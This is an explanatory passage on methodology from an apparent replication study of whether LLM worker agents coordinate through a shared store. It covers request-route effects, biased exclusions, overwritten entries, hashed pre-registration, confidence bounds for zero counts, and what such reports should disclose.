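The route that requests take to a model can also matter. The second researcher reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. On that route, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini often put several commands in one reply, which they never did on the original route. The software rejected these replies. The researchers later sent a set of 50 identical GPT-5.4 mini requests once directly to OpenAI and twice through OpenRouter, with and without an explicit setting for randomness. The two OpenRouter sets produced 7 and 8 replies with several commands, and the direct set produced none. The researchers could not tell whether OpenRouter had altered the requests or reached a different version of the model.

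These exclusions were not random. In the follow-up condition with a shared store and the clause about checking again, the first command in a rejected GPT-5.4 mini reply was a write in 87 of 173 cases. The software was thus removing workers that were about to save something, the step where models differed most. Between 6 and 27 of the 50 runs had a cross-agent read, depending on whether all the excluded runs are counted as failures or successes. That range is a much less misleading summary than 6 of 29 valid runs.

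Overwritten entries caused the opposite error by making workers look coordinated when they weren't. With the new wording, 17 of GPT-5 nano's 50 runs included a cross-agent read, although none of its workers listed the store. In 61 of the 76 cross-agent reads, a worker read back a name it had used itself, such as "calc", after a peer had overwritten the value. When the researchers excluded these reads, only 2 of the 17 runs still included a cross-agent read. Giving each worker's entries a separate prefix would prevent these collisions while keeping the entries visible.

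### Fixing decisions before seeing results

Researchers can also mislead themselves by changing the rules after they see the data, for example by dropping a condition that failed or choosing the count that looks best. Abrahamsson and colleagues limited this with hashed locks. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. Each researcher hashed the relevant files and emailed the other a code covering the whole set, so anyone could later check that the files hadn't changed. Corrections had to go in new, dated files.

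The rebuild added a different safeguard, because a programming mistake in one version was unlikely to appear in the other. This is how the effects of the reply rules and the request route were found. But because the first researcher had designed the study and written the protocol, the rebuild could reveal software mistakes more easily than design weaknesses.

The researchers also recorded their departures from the plan. They had meant to lock the original results before the replication began, but did so only after the second researcher had locked the replication's results. Eight of the 11 original conditions ran on 31 October, three weeks after the first researcher had received a table of early results from the version with new wording. That researcher also asked for five conditions to be rerun after learning how many runs had been lost, but not the results of the surviving runs.

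These departures matter because the first researcher was not blind to all the replication data. They matter less for the main causal results, because the original prompts and settings were already fixed and the later tests of the private store and the clause followed the planned order. In those tests, both researchers locked the design before collecting any data, and both locked their results before exchanging them.

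### What zero out of fifty rules out

If no worker reads a peer's entry in 50 runs, the behaviour may still occur. The 95% interval that Abrahamsson and colleagues used has, for zero successes in $n$ runs, an upper limit of

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}.$$

If a behaviour never appears in 50 runs, the upper limit on its true rate is about 7%. A behaviour with a true rate of 2% would be absent from about 36% of 50-run experiments, since $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$. At that rate, a company that ran the system 10,000 times a day would see the behaviour about 200 times a day. An experimenter would need around 380 runs with no cases to bring the upper limit below 1%.

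A long series of zeros applies only to the conditions tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash's workers made no cross-agent reads in 900 early runs. If we treat those runs as one sample, the upper limit on the share of runs with such a read is about 0.4%, yet the same model succeeded every time when the store was filled in advance. With private stores, a count of zero is not evidence about the model, because the software makes cross-agent reads impossible.

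### What to disclose

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend publishing the reply rules, the request route, the settings actually sent and the model version returned. Their original program did not record the version. For a claim about emergent coordination, a report should disclose:

- the full text of every prompt, task and tool description, including any instruction to look at the store;
- who can see each entry and when, and which actions the software blocks;
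- who wrote and read each value, with times;
- the model version, request route and settings for each call;
- the rule for accepting replies, and the results with excluded runs counted both ways;
- the number of independent runs in every condition, including conditions that failed;
- which decisions the researchers fixed before seeing results, and where they departed from them.
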